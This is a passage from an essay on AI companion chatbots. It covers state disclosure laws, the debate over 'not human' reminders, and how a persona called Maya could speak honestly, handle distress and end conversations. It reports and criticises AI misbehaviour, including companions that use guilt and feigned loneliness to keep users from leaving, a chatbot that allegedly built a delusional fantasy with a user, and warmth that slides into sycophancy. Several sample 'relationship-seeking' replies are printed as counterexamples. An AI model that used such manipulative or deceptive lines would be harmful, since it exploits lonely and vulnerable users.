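One New York State Senate bill would have gone further, requiring providers to tell users in bold capitals that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), an interview with the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, describes the state's notice as if it included those words, but section 1702 does not currently contain them. The longer notice would have corrected a likely mistake about Maya's nature, though its wording implied more certainty than anyone has about whether an AI can feel.

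Companies can also label a product as AI and make a misleading claim about it in the same phrase. For example, *Beyond humanism* quotes Replika's description "The AI companion who cares". A notice that merely repeats "AI" will not correct the claim that the companion cares.

Some laws deal with these other beliefs by restricting what the companion may do. Washington will require providers to take reasonable steps to stop companions from using certain techniques on minors, such as pretending to be lonely when the user wants to leave, building a romantic bond, or presenting a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship. Maya could not respond to a 15-year-old's goodbye there with "Don't leave me alone tonight". The statute doesn't clearly prevent Maya from saying this to the man, because the line doesn't contradict the notice that Maya isn't human, though a story about Maya's own schooldays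 probably would.

Oregon will require similar measures. According to BillTrack50's summary of the state's law, providers must take reasonable steps to stop AI companions from claiming to be sentient to users known to be minors.

New York has gone furthest. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans outputs suggesting that a companion is human, is alive, has human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. The ban also covers fictional characters, so a provider can't defend telling a child such things by calling them make-believe.

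The law will also affect adults, although news coverage describes it as a law for children. Providers may offer the banned features only to users they have confirmed, by an approved method, are not minors. In New York, Maya can't tell the man "I missed you" if nobody has checked his age. Until the state's regulations on age checks take effect, a user's own statement that he is an adult doesn't count.

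Maya also can't ask whether his sister ever called back. The law bans companions from using personal matters that a user mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago, and from asking unsolicited questions about emotions. The question about his sister is honest, and it may be the most useful thing Maya says all evening. Banning it along with "I missed you" prevents some false beliefs but also takes away real support. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

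| Rule | Is it human? | Does it feel? | Does it care about me? | Whose interest does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not human" notices | Corrects the mistake | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Washington's limits for minors | Bans claims to be human | Bans feigned distress at a goodbye | Bans romantic bonds and encouraging exclusive reliance | Bans purchases framed as saving the relationship |
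| New York's limits for minors and unchecked users | Bans suggesting it | Bans suggesting human emotions | Bans implying a personal relationship | Bans putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails |
| Connecticut's subscription notice | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Reveals whether the provider can withdraw the service | Leaves most of it alone |

The last row comes from a part of Connecticut's act that isn't specific to companions. Since October 1, 2026, anyone selling a subscription to an AI product there must tell customers in writing whether the provider can limit or end their access, or reduce the quality of what they get. A man who hears "I'm here for you" every night may learn more from that disclosure than from another notice that Maya isn't human.

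None of these notices covers who can read what he types. Campos-Castillo points out that companion platforms don't have the legal duties of confidentiality that therapists have. A user could know that Maya is an AI and still assume their conversations are as private as a therapy session.

### The case against reminders

In February 2026, Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, published an opinion paper arguing that repeated reminders may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their argument, which mixes well-supported claims with guesses.

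Their best-supported claim is that ignorance isn't what makes people attached to chatbots. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to an AI and form strong attachments anyway. Some participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also became attached. Reminding such people that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to prevent attachment.

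This doesn't show that reminders have no effect. Knowing that a chatbot is an AI could slightly weaken people's attachment to it without preventing it. In the experiments on first labels, people felt a little less close to a partner they thought was an AI.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge or gossip about them, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. A reminder that Maya isn't human might therefore encourage the man to confide more and so become more attached.

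There is evidence for both steps, but it is conjecture that a reminder would trigger them. The man already knows that Maya can't gossip about him at work, so the reminder would have to work by bringing that to mind at the right moment. It could just as easily bring to mind that nobody is listening. Kleinert and colleagues found that people wrote less, on average, to a partner labelled as an AI. This is the opposite of what this argument implies, although those people were being told for the first time, not reminded.

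#### Distress

The argument about isolated users is more worrying. Someone who turns to Maya because he has nobody else may feel worse when a notice reminds him that Maya is an AI. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on what they call a bittersweet paradox, in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant who was sharing personal difficulties with an AI companion reflected, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that it felt like having no one else. Across the study, the researchers found emotional dependence together with some form of relational harm 25 times, and the harms included negative emotions in 10 of those cases. These counts only record that dependence and harm appeared together, so they can't show which caused which.

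The study didn't test reminders, but it makes it plausible that the thought hurts and shows that a person can have it while confiding, which is when a notice might appear. A notice could make the thought more frequent or more painful. It could also become so familiar that people stop reading it, as they do with cookie banners, in which case it would neither hurt nor help.

The most serious claim, which also has the least evidence, is Campos-Castillo's warning that a reminder might lead a vulnerable user to think about suicide as a way of joining the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died had expressed such a wish in a final message. Two teenagers who died had written repeatedly in their notebooks about "shifting", a term from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that nobody knows whether that interest led to risky chatbot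 use or whether distress caused both. Neither account describes a reminder as playing any part.

A provider should still take seriously the possibility that reminders endanger people in crisis, because such a severe harm, even if very rare, could outweigh a small benefit to everyone else. That possibility is a reason to study how reminders affect people in crisis, but it doesn't establish that reminders harm them.

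### The case for reminders

The simplest argument for repeating the AI label is that people don't keep everything they know in mind. The man read Maya's first message months ago, and almost everything Maya has written since has sounded like it came from a friend. Yun and colleagues note that people who know a chatbot is programmed may still attribute intentions to it.

This supports reminders less than it seems to. The man hasn't forgotten that Maya is an AI, and would say so if anyone asked. He is more likely to forget what that implies, for example that nobody will notice if he stops replying. If a notice repeats only that Maya is an AI, he has to work out the implications himself.

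Reminders can also help by interrupting long sessions. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* lists the three-hourly notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use". California and Oregon likewise pair their reminders for minors with advice to take a break. Someone who has been typing since eight o'clock might see the notice at eleven, realize how late it is and go to bed. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's point that users already know they are talking to an AI doesn't count against this benefit, because those users may still have lost track of time.

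If interruption is the aim, though, a time limit is more direct. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a California law signed in September will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots.

#### Children and people with delusions

The argument that users already know they are talking to an AI is weakest for people who may not know it. Washington's legislature justified its additional reminders for minors by finding that companions are more likely to "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for them. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* describes a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, withdrew from his family and may have believed the chatbot was real before he died by suicide.

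That account is as hard to interpret as the ones on the other side. "Real" could mean that the boy thought a person was typing, which a notice might have corrected. It could also mean that he thought the character was alive in some other way, and a notice saying "not human" might not have changed that belief. Both sides of this dispute cite the deaths of young people, and nobody knows what a reminder would have done in any of these cases.

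*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that adults with serious mental illness may also not realise that a chatbot can't provide care in a crisis. They could infer this from "You are not communicating with a human" if they understood the notice well, but the laws leave them to make that inference.

For people with delusions, the danger of a chatbot may depend little on whether they think it is human. *Technological folie à deux* proposes that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases can reinforce each other, so that harmful beliefs grow stronger, the relationship seems deeper and the user becomes more isolated. If Maya kept agreeing that the neighbours were spying on the man, a notice that Maya was an AI would not correct his belief. He might even trust Maya more because he assumed a machine had no reason to lie.

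### What experiments have and haven't settled

No experiment has settled whether reminders help or harm. The experiments on AI labels mostly tested a first disclosure, while reminders go to people who already know they are talking to an AI. The longer trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues did not vary how often participants were reminded. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

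The new laws may provide some evidence, because from January 2027 minors should get notices every hour in Washington and every three hours in Oregon. Researchers could compare how the time minors spend with companions changes in the two states. The comparison would be imperfect, because Washington is also restricting manipulative techniques, Oregon has its own limits on companions, and many minors will have told the provider that they are adults. It would be even less useful for people like the man, whose conversations end before either notice would appear.

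### Choosing the moment

Providers have to comply with rules whose effects are unknown. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that a reminder is more likely to hurt someone who is talking about loneliness than someone in a less emotional conversation, and that it may sometimes be better to withhold it. Section 1702 and Washington's statute make no exception for such cases, so a provider who waited until a user had stopped crying could break the law.

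But both statutes require a reminder *at least* every three hours, so the provider may send one sooner. If a user who has been discussing his divorce turns to what to cook tomorrow during the third hour, that is a better time for the reminder than ten minutes later, when he may have returned to the divorce. The next three hours would then run from the earlier reminder. Providers have much less room to choose with minors, whose reminders are hourly.

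Connecticut's permanent line of text doesn't interrupt a painful conversation, but it is easier to ignore than a periodic notice and can't prompt anyone to take a break. New York's and Washington's statutes don't specify whether such a line would satisfy their three-hour rules, so a provider operating in all three states would be safer sending the periodic notices as well.

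## Writing the disclosure and setting the persona's behaviour

If a statute prescribes the wording of a notice, that settles a sentence or two of what Maya tells the man. The designer writes the rest and has six choices to make, roughly in the order the man will meet them. Most of the recommendations below rest on studies of AI, but the advice on giving a reason to expect help is inferred from placebo trials, because nobody has tested an honest rationale with a persona.

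| Choice | Recommendation | Evidence behind it | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to say before first use | State that Maya is an AI, that nobody will check on the user, and how the provider earns money | AI studies, in which people who knew the label still felt attached; the longer wording is untested | New users can't say what would happen if they stopped replying |
| What reason to give for expecting help | Cite modest results from people who knew they were talking to an AI | Inferred from placebo trials | Users expect a cure for loneliness, or blame themselves when they feel no better |
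| How Maya speaks of itself | A friendly manner without feelings, needs or a past | AI experiments, with mixed results | Users apologise to Maya for having been away |
| How Maya answers "Do you care about me?" | Answer briefly and truthfully, then return to the user | AI experiments on understanding and caring; the wording is untested | Users stop confiding after the answer, or still think Maya would miss them |
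| What Maya does in distress | Contradict dangerous beliefs, direct the user to a person, and admit what Maya can't do | Developers' own tests and reports of single cases | A user sees the crisis number repeatedly while the conversation carries on as before |
| How a conversation or the service ends | Let people leave at once, and make a closure final and explained | An audit of companion apps, an experiment and users' posts | Conversations grow longer after users say goodnight |

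### Three opening messages

The shortest honest opening is a bare label:

> Maya is an AI system. You are not talking to a person.

A designer who wants to raise expectations truthfully could add a reason:

> Maya is an AI system, not a person. In studies of other chatbots, people who knew they were talking to an AI felt a little less lonely, on average, straight after a conversation. Nobody is sure why. Putting a bad day into words may help, and so may being asked a good question. You don't have to expect it to work. You can use Maya as much or as little as you like.

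The full disclosure continues with the limits and the money:

> In a week-long study, the relief seemed to be gone by the next day. Maya can't ring anyone, and if you stop writing, nobody will check on you. If you might be in danger, call the emergency services. We store your conversations, and our staff can read them. You pay us monthly, so we earn more if you keep using Maya, whether or not it helps you.

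The reason is modelled on the script that Kaptchuk and colleagues used for irritable bowel syndrome. They credited their result partly to an accurate account of what is known about placebos, encouragement to suspend disbelief, a "positive but realistic expectancy" and instructions to keep up the ritual of taking the pills. Maya's message attempts all of these except the ritual, since a duty to chat every night could leave less time for other people. It also omits the script's comparison with Pavlov's dogs, because no study has shown that people have a conditioned response to chatbots. Saying that the chats "may" help is safer than claiming to know how they work.

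A written message will probably have less effect than the script did. Staff explained the placebo in person, and patients who took it heard a short reminder 11 days later. The man may not read Maya's version, and if he does, it will take him only 20 seconds.

Each sentence needs checking both for truth and for what it implies.

| Sentence | Is it true? | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
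| Maya is an AI system. | Yes | That it is neutral, as a calculator is |
| You are not talking to a person. | Yes, unless staff sometimes take over | That no person will ever see the conversation |
| In studies of other chatbots, people felt a little less lonely… | Yes, for sessions of about 15 minutes | That a chatbot does more good than a film, which the studies don't show |
| Nobody is sure why. | Yes | That the cause must be something remarkable |
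| Putting a bad day into words may help, and so may a good question. | Plausible | That researchers have isolated these causes |
| You don't have to expect it to work. | Yes, as permission to try | That expectations make no difference |
| Use Maya when you want to and skip it when you don't. | It is advice | That any amount of use is harmless |
| In a week-long study, the relief seemed to be gone by the next day. | Yes, on average | That nobody gains anything lasting |
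| Maya can't ring anyone, and if you stop writing, nobody will check on you. | Only if the provider has no such arrangement | That nobody monitors conversations at all |
| If you might be in danger, call the emergency services. | It is advice | That anything short of danger is a matter for Maya |
| We store your conversations, and our staff can read them. | Depends on the provider | That staff would notice an emergency |
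| You pay us every month, so we earn more if you keep using Maya… | Yes, for a subscription | That a company this frank must be trustworthy in everything else |

The bare label corrects only the belief that Maya is human. The reason adds an expectation of help but corrects no other belief. It also advertises the product, so a provider has an incentive to show it alone. The full disclosure covers what the man can expect from the relationship and whose interest Maya serves, but its length is a disadvantage.

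A sensible compromise is to put the label, the sentence about nobody checking and the sentence about money on the first screen, in whatever words local law requires. The reason and its limits could follow on the next screen. They should stay together, because a provider that displays the encouraging study and hides the discouraging one behind a link is using a true statement to mislead users.

In February 2025, the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and the law professor Glenn Cohen published *Disclosure, Humanizing, and Contextual Vulnerability of Generative AI Chatbots* in *NEJM AI*. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the article, regulators must decide whether to make app makers disclose generative AI chatbots. The other two topics in the title, humanizing and contextual vulnerability, both matter for Maya. A bare label may be enough for a chatbot that helps with tax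 forms, but it is less likely to be enough for one that talks like a friend to people who open it because they are lonely.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it wants to avoid AI systems exploiting people's emotions to increase engagement or revenue at the expense of their well-being, but users can't check an intention. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a public document of explicit rules for its models' behaviour, which is easier to check because outsiders can examine and question it. Maya's provider could publish its rules too, including whether it rewards Maya for keeping people talking. OpenAI describes its document as evolving, so users who relied on such rules would need to know when they changed.

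### How Maya speaks of itself

Maya could talk as if it had a life of its own, talk warmly without claiming one, or keep pointing out that it is a machine. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, defends the second option under the heading "warmth without selfhood". ChatGPT may use familiar words such as "think" and "remember", because they help people who know little about the technology. It may answer "How are you doing?" with "I'm doing well", because the question is small talk and constant reminders that it has no feelings grow tiresome. It should not have an invented backstory, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself. The essay predicts that these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion".

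Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes stricter rules for minors, which are meant to stop its Gemini chatbot from acting as their companion, claiming to be human or to have human attributes, or using language that simulates intimacy. These rules are for general assistants, and Anthropic likewise says Claude is not designed for emotional support. Maya is designed for it, so the man will bring it the kind of conversations that these companies treat as secondary.

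*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) is the best test of a persona's description of its own mind. Banks and Li asked passers-by at community fairs, shops and a museum to spend 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion made with the Replika app. Some participants first read that Jackie computes its answers from a database and simulates social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it". Others read that Jackie thinks, and that its warmth comes from deep mind and emotion.

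Describing Jackie as having a mind made people somewhat more willing to see it as a companion who could be present and in step with them, but no more willing to think it could inspire or improve them. Both ratings were low overall, averaging 2.6 and 3.3 out of 7. If a designer drops claims about Maya's inner life, users may therefore feel somewhat less accompanied, but they will probably find talking to Maya almost as worthwhile. However, Banks and Li measured first impressions, not relief. An honest provider also could not use either description, because even the description of Jackie as mindless is more certain than the evidence allows.

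Personal revelations are also an unreliable way to create closeness. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* summarises earlier experiments with chatbots that disclosed things about themselves. In some, the disclosures led users to share deeper thoughts over time, but in one, even deep and reciprocal disclosure did not produce intimacy. Because the evidence for a benefit is mixed, a designer has little reason to accept the certain drawback of making things up.

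Some users don't want this restraint. One replied to the OpenAI essay, "We aren't confused about the nature of these relationships", and asked the company to trust adults to take part in them knowingly. That is a fair objection to a rule against fiction that users write themselves, but it doesn't justify Maya starting a fiction with someone who came to talk about his sister.

### "Do you care about me?"

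A plain yes would probably please the man most. But Rubin and colleagues found that people discount an AI's care more than its understanding, so Maya loses fairly little by not claiming to care if its other replies show that it has followed what he wrote.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model reply to a similar remark, from a user who prefers talking to AIs to talking to people. ChatGPT says that it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them, and that people can show care in ways beyond words on a screen. It also asks what makes talking to it feel easier. This question is the best part of the reply, because the answer might be something he could change, such as a fear of being judged.

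The reply also includes "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me". Most people would take this as politeness, but this user has just said he prefers AIs to people, so he is more likely to take it literally.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) notes that even such small percentages amount to hundreds of thousands of people. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's updated model gave the desired answer 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. These scores measure agreement with OpenAI's own description of a good answer and don't show whether users contacted friends afterwards. The clinicians who judged such replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

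Maya could answer like this:

> Not the way a friend would. I'm an AI, and there's little evidence that AIs like me feel anything. I don't run between our chats, so I can't worry about you. I can keep track of what you tell me and help you think about it. What made you ask tonight?

The designer can defend each statement, provided the program really is idle between chats. "No, I'm a program" would be shorter but more hurtful. OpenAI asks its models to answer questions about consciousness by acknowledging the subject's complexity and inviting discussion. This approach suits someone curious about machine minds better than someone who wants to know if he matters to anybody.

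### One evening, rewritten

The same principles apply to ordinary conversation. Suppose the man comes back to Maya after four days away.

| What happens | A relationship-seeking reply | An honest reply | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He opens the app | "I missed you! Where have you been?" | "Hello again. Last time, you were waiting for your sister to call. Did she?" | The feeling and the reproach go; the question about his life stays |
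| He writes that she didn't, and that work was awful | "I know how that feels. My sister once ignored me for months." | "So you had a bad day and nobody to tell about it. What happened at work?" | The invented sister goes; the reply still follows what he wrote |
| He writes that only Maya understands him | "We've always understood each other. You don't need her." | "I only hear your side of it, and she may have a reason. Would you like to work out a message to her?" | The shared history and the claim on him go; mild disagreement comes in |
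| He says goodnight | "Already? I'll be lonely without you." | "Good night. Good luck with the meeting tomorrow." | The need goes; the good wishes stay |

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) argue in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that a relationship with an AI can feel mutual because the AI responds to what the user has just written, carries earlier conversations forward and seems to be somebody. The honest replies still respond to what the man has just written. Where the law allows, they also use a record of what he told Maya before, but they don't suggest that both of them lived through those conversations. They do as little as possible to suggest that Maya is somebody.

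The man loses the experience of being missed, which may matter a great deal if nobody else has missed him lately. He also loses the company of a fellow sufferer. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by relationship-avoiding models, but their emotional health was no worse. Those models were colder than the replies in the table, so his loss might be smaller.

Much of what draws people to a chatbot doesn't require it to have feelings. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that people valued language models because they were always available, allowed anonymity, didn't judge and imposed no burden on anyone. If Maya says "I'll be lonely without you", she removes one of these attractions, because the man then has somebody else's loneliness to look after.

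Young people interviewed for *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* also wanted chatbots with human-like qualities that echo empathy, as long as they support clinicians and don't replace them. The honest replies are meant to provide that, but Maya has to be warm without simply agreeing with users. The steering that made Kirk and colleagues' models warmer also made them more likely to agree. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy are different model behaviours, which the company can train and test separately. If that is right, the link between warmth and agreement in the trial came from the steering method, and a designer can avoid it.

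### When someone is in distress

Kaptchuk and colleagues excluded patients with unexplained weight loss, fever or blood in the stools, because they might have had a condition that a placebo would leave untreated. Maya, however, accepts anyone who downloads it. De Freitas and Cohen (2024) warned in *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps* that people sometimes bring crises to apps sold for general wellness, and that the apps sometimes respond in ways that increase the danger. Maya therefore has to screen users during the conversation.

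Repeating the AI label and giving a crisis number may not be enough. CTV News' *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide* covers the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, in October 2025. His father alleges that Gemini spent weeks building an elaborate delusional fantasy with him. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* reports Google's response that Gemini had clarified that it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". If both accounts are accurate, Gemini continued the fantasy while giving these reminders and referrals. One case can't show what would have prevented the death, but it is a reason to judge Maya on the whole conversation and not on whether the crisis number appeared.

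The father's lawsuit asks the court to make Google end conversations that involve self-harm. This would stop a chatbot from making things worse, but it could also leave someone alone in a crisis. No trial has compared ending these conversations with continuing them. Google has chosen to continue them, and says Gemini will now focus on connecting users with other people and avoid validating harmful behaviour.

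ChatGPT takes a similar approach in OpenAI's published example, where a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. It tells him plainly that nothing can do this, suggests ways to calm down, such as naming five things he can see, and lists people he could talk to, including the US crisis line, 988. The contradiction is important because a sympathetic reply that avoided the question could strengthen the delusion.

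Towards the end, however, ChatGPT tells him "You are not alone in this conversation." For someone in danger, whether anyone else is there is a practical question, and no person is. Maya should be exact about it:

> I'm an AI, and I can't send anyone to you. Please call 988 now, or ring someone who can come over. If it's hard to know how to start, I can help you work out what to say.

The evidence for this approach comes from AI systems, and placebo trials offer no guidance on it. That evidence covers the quality of replies, but not how they affected the people who received them.

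### Saying goodbye

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, also by De Freitas, describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to end a conversation. One companion wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?" and another described grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment with members of the general public, such tactics kept people engaged longer.

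De Freitas thinks these tactics work by making the user feel responsible for the AI, so that leaving means abandoning a companion that seems to need the user, as well as giving up a source of comfort. This would explain why labelling the persona as an AI offers little protection. De Freitas also predicts that the tactics work best on the most attached users, but this is still untested. A Center for Democracy and Technology report on manipulative design in chatbots (CDT, 2026) covers simulated vulnerability and the prolonging of conversations. To avoid these tactics, Maya replies in one line when the man says goodnight and doesn't ask another question.

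Leaving a companion for good is harder. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some posters felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers want users to be able to control what a companion remembers, take their data elsewhere and set limits that it follows. They also want platforms to offer technical and emotional help with leaving. Nobody verified the posters' ages, and people who post about their chatbots are probably more attached than most, so the study can't show how common these feelings are.

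Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people respond to losing an AI companion by closely reading about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. People who treated their companion as a person grieved more intensely. Those who thought the loss was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it, for instance by loading old conversations into another app. People who had chosen to leave seemed to reach closure more easily, but people who are ready to let go may also be more likely to choose to leave.

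The researchers turned these findings into mock-ups of a cloud-shaped companion that presents itself as temporary from the start. When the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites him to consider ending the connection. In another mock-up, the companion proposes the ending and tells the user that the things he practised "leave with you, not with me". The researchers have not tested whether the designs help. The proposal to part could feel like a rejection, and some of the posters were distressed because they believed their AI had broken up with them. The quoted line would also be false if the company kept the conversations.

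De Freitas would keep companions constantly available and remove abrupt updates and appeals to guilt. He hopes users can carry the security they get from a companion into the rest of their lives, as they might with a dependable friend, but he calls the evidence tentative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues see the companion as practice for human relationships. For the man, the safer design stays available but makes leaving easy. One Reddit user who quit followed two rules, no last message and no replacement character, so the button to close the account should work immediately, without a farewell from Maya.

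The proposals also conflict over data. Namvarpour and colleagues want people to be able to take their histories with them, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who moved their histories to new apps were often trying to revive what they had lost. A provider can address both concerns by letting the man download his conversations as a readable record without advertising the file as a way to bring Maya back.

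If the company shuts Maya down, it should send the notice in its own name:

> We are closing Maya on 1 March because too few people pay for it. This is our decision. It is permanent, and you won't be able to recover Maya afterwards. You can download your conversations until 1 March, and then we will delete them. People have grieved when apps like this closed. If you do, it may help to tell someone you trust.

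The sentence about recovery is there because people who blamed the company for a change tended to believe that their companion was still intact behind the new restrictions, and kept trying to rescue it. An honest notice has to name the company as the cause, so it should also make clear that the companion is no longer there to be rescued.

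## Testing a disclosed persona

Nobody has tested most of Maya's wording, and trials of AI companions have generally been too short, or recruited people who were not lonely enough, to show whether Maya would help the man. A better trial would recruit lonely adults who want to try something new in the evenings and follow them for six months. For the first 12 weeks, each person would be in one of five groups, chosen at random:

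- *Maya with a bare label.* People learn that Maya is an AI system and not a person.
- *Maya with a label and a rationale.* They also read why the chats may help, including the evidence that the relief may not last.
- *A plain assistant.* They get the same AI model, the same memory of earlier chats and the same rationale, but no name or character.
- *Guided writing.* They answer set questions about their day in a private journal, after reading an equally hopeful explanation.
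- *A waiting list.* They get nothing for 12 weeks and can then choose any of the others.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Maya with a bare label and the waiting list | What people gain from having Maya, for whatever reason |
| Maya with a rationale and Maya with a bare label | What the explanation adds |
| Maya with a rationale and the plain assistant | What the name, character and manner add |
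| Maya with a rationale and guided writing | What replies from an AI add to putting the day into words |
| Guided writing and the waiting list | What a regular activity and some hope can do without AI |

The waiting list is included because people often improve anyway. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 trials in which some people got an app or program without its active component. Those people's depression scores improved by 0.44 standard deviations from the start of the trials to the end.

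A two-week trial in Canada shows why the writing group matters. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that 296 first-semester students either texted another student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the journal group, the 2% drop might have looked like a small benefit from the chatbot. But the trial had no waiting-list group, so it can't show whether the chatbot and the journal both helped slightly or neither did.

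### What people get and what they hear

The five groups leave out the most direct test of what honesty costs, in which some people would talk to Maya and hear that she was a woman in an office. Placebo researchers have a method for this, the balanced placebo design. Half the participants get a drug and half a placebo. Within each half, some hear the truth about what they got and the others hear the opposite. Here are some invented gains in alertness from such an experiment with coffee:

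| | Hears "caffeine" | Hears "no caffeine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets caffeine** | 10 | 5 |
| **Gets no caffeine** | 4 | 0 |

Caffeine alone adds 5 points and belief alone adds 4, but together they add 10. The extra point is an interaction, meaning the drug does more for people who know they have taken it. Researchers in ordinary drug trials assume there is no interaction when they subtract the placebo group's improvement from the drug group's. Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016) tested that assumption in "Drug*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation", using 480 healthy volunteers and the drug hydroxyzine.

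Yin and colleagues used the same design for emotional support, with human and AI authors in place of the drug and the placebo. Rubin and colleagues used half of this design in their experiments, giving everyone the same thing and varying only the description. Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011), in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, call this half version the most common design in placebo research.

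The full design involves lying to half the participants. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, contrast this with an ordinary drug trial, where patients know they might get a placebo. They don't think explaining the lie afterwards makes up for it, since participants lost the chance to decide whether to take part in deceptive research. They also quote the American Psychological Association's rules, which forbid deception that researchers can expect to cause severe emotional distress.

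A lie about who wrote one message lasts only minutes, but a lonely man who had confided in "a woman in an office" for 12 weeks could be badly hurt to learn that she didn't exist. New York's notice rule would probably forbid the lie there anyway.

Miller and colleagues suggest a compromise called authorised deception. The consent form warns people that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", and those who still want to take part agree to be misled. Enck and colleagues cite a pain experiment in which such a warning did not distort the results. The warning would probably work less well in a study of online support, because people told that the study involves a lie will soon guess what the lie is, and those who really were talking to a human would also doubt that they were.

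An honest trial therefore has to leave out the group that thinks Maya is human, and can't measure how much the AI label reduces the benefit over several months. It can still test whether the rationale helps more when it comes with a persona, by adding a sixth group that gets the plain assistant with a bare label.

### Matching expectations

Guided writing is a fair comparison only if people expect as much from it as from Maya. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* argues that psychologists almost never check this, and that they can't attribute a difference between groups to the treatment unless expectations are equal.

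People may well expect more from an AI than from a notebook. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. It did neither, but people still expected to do better with it. In a second experiment, they also thought afterwards that they had, although they made about as many errors as without it.

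Researchers can deal with this before the trial starts by showing each introduction to a separate set of lonely adults, asking how much less lonely they would expect to feel after 12 weeks, and rewriting the texts until the averages match. They should also ask the trial's own participants after the first session and again a few weeks later, because dull sessions can lower the expectations that a good introduction raised. The waiting list can't be matched, and the two Maya groups are an exception because the rationale is supposed to change what people expect.

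Adjusting for expectations in the analysis instead of doing this work could remove part of a real benefit, because a good first week with Maya would also raise people's expectations.

A disclosed persona may show little benefit over a well-matched comparison. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared purpose-built digital treatments with collections of the popular content people find when looking for help online. Participants found the two almost equally credible, and the results of the two differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

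### How many people

The smaller the effect, the more people a trial needs. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ SMD² ≈ 15.7 ÷ SMD²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance that the trial detects the effect if it is real. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

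| SMD | An effect of about this size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Open-label placebos on average | 128 |
| 0.20 | Sham physical and psychological treatments for pain, in the short term | 392 |
| 0.09 | Open-label placebos on objective outcomes | About 1,940 |

*Placebo analgesia in physical and psychological interventions* (Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Phalip and colleagues, 2023) combined trials that compared a treatment, a sham treatment and no treatment. The sham accounted for 39% of the treatments' short-term benefit. The researchers found no placebo effect at later follow-ups, though few trials included them.

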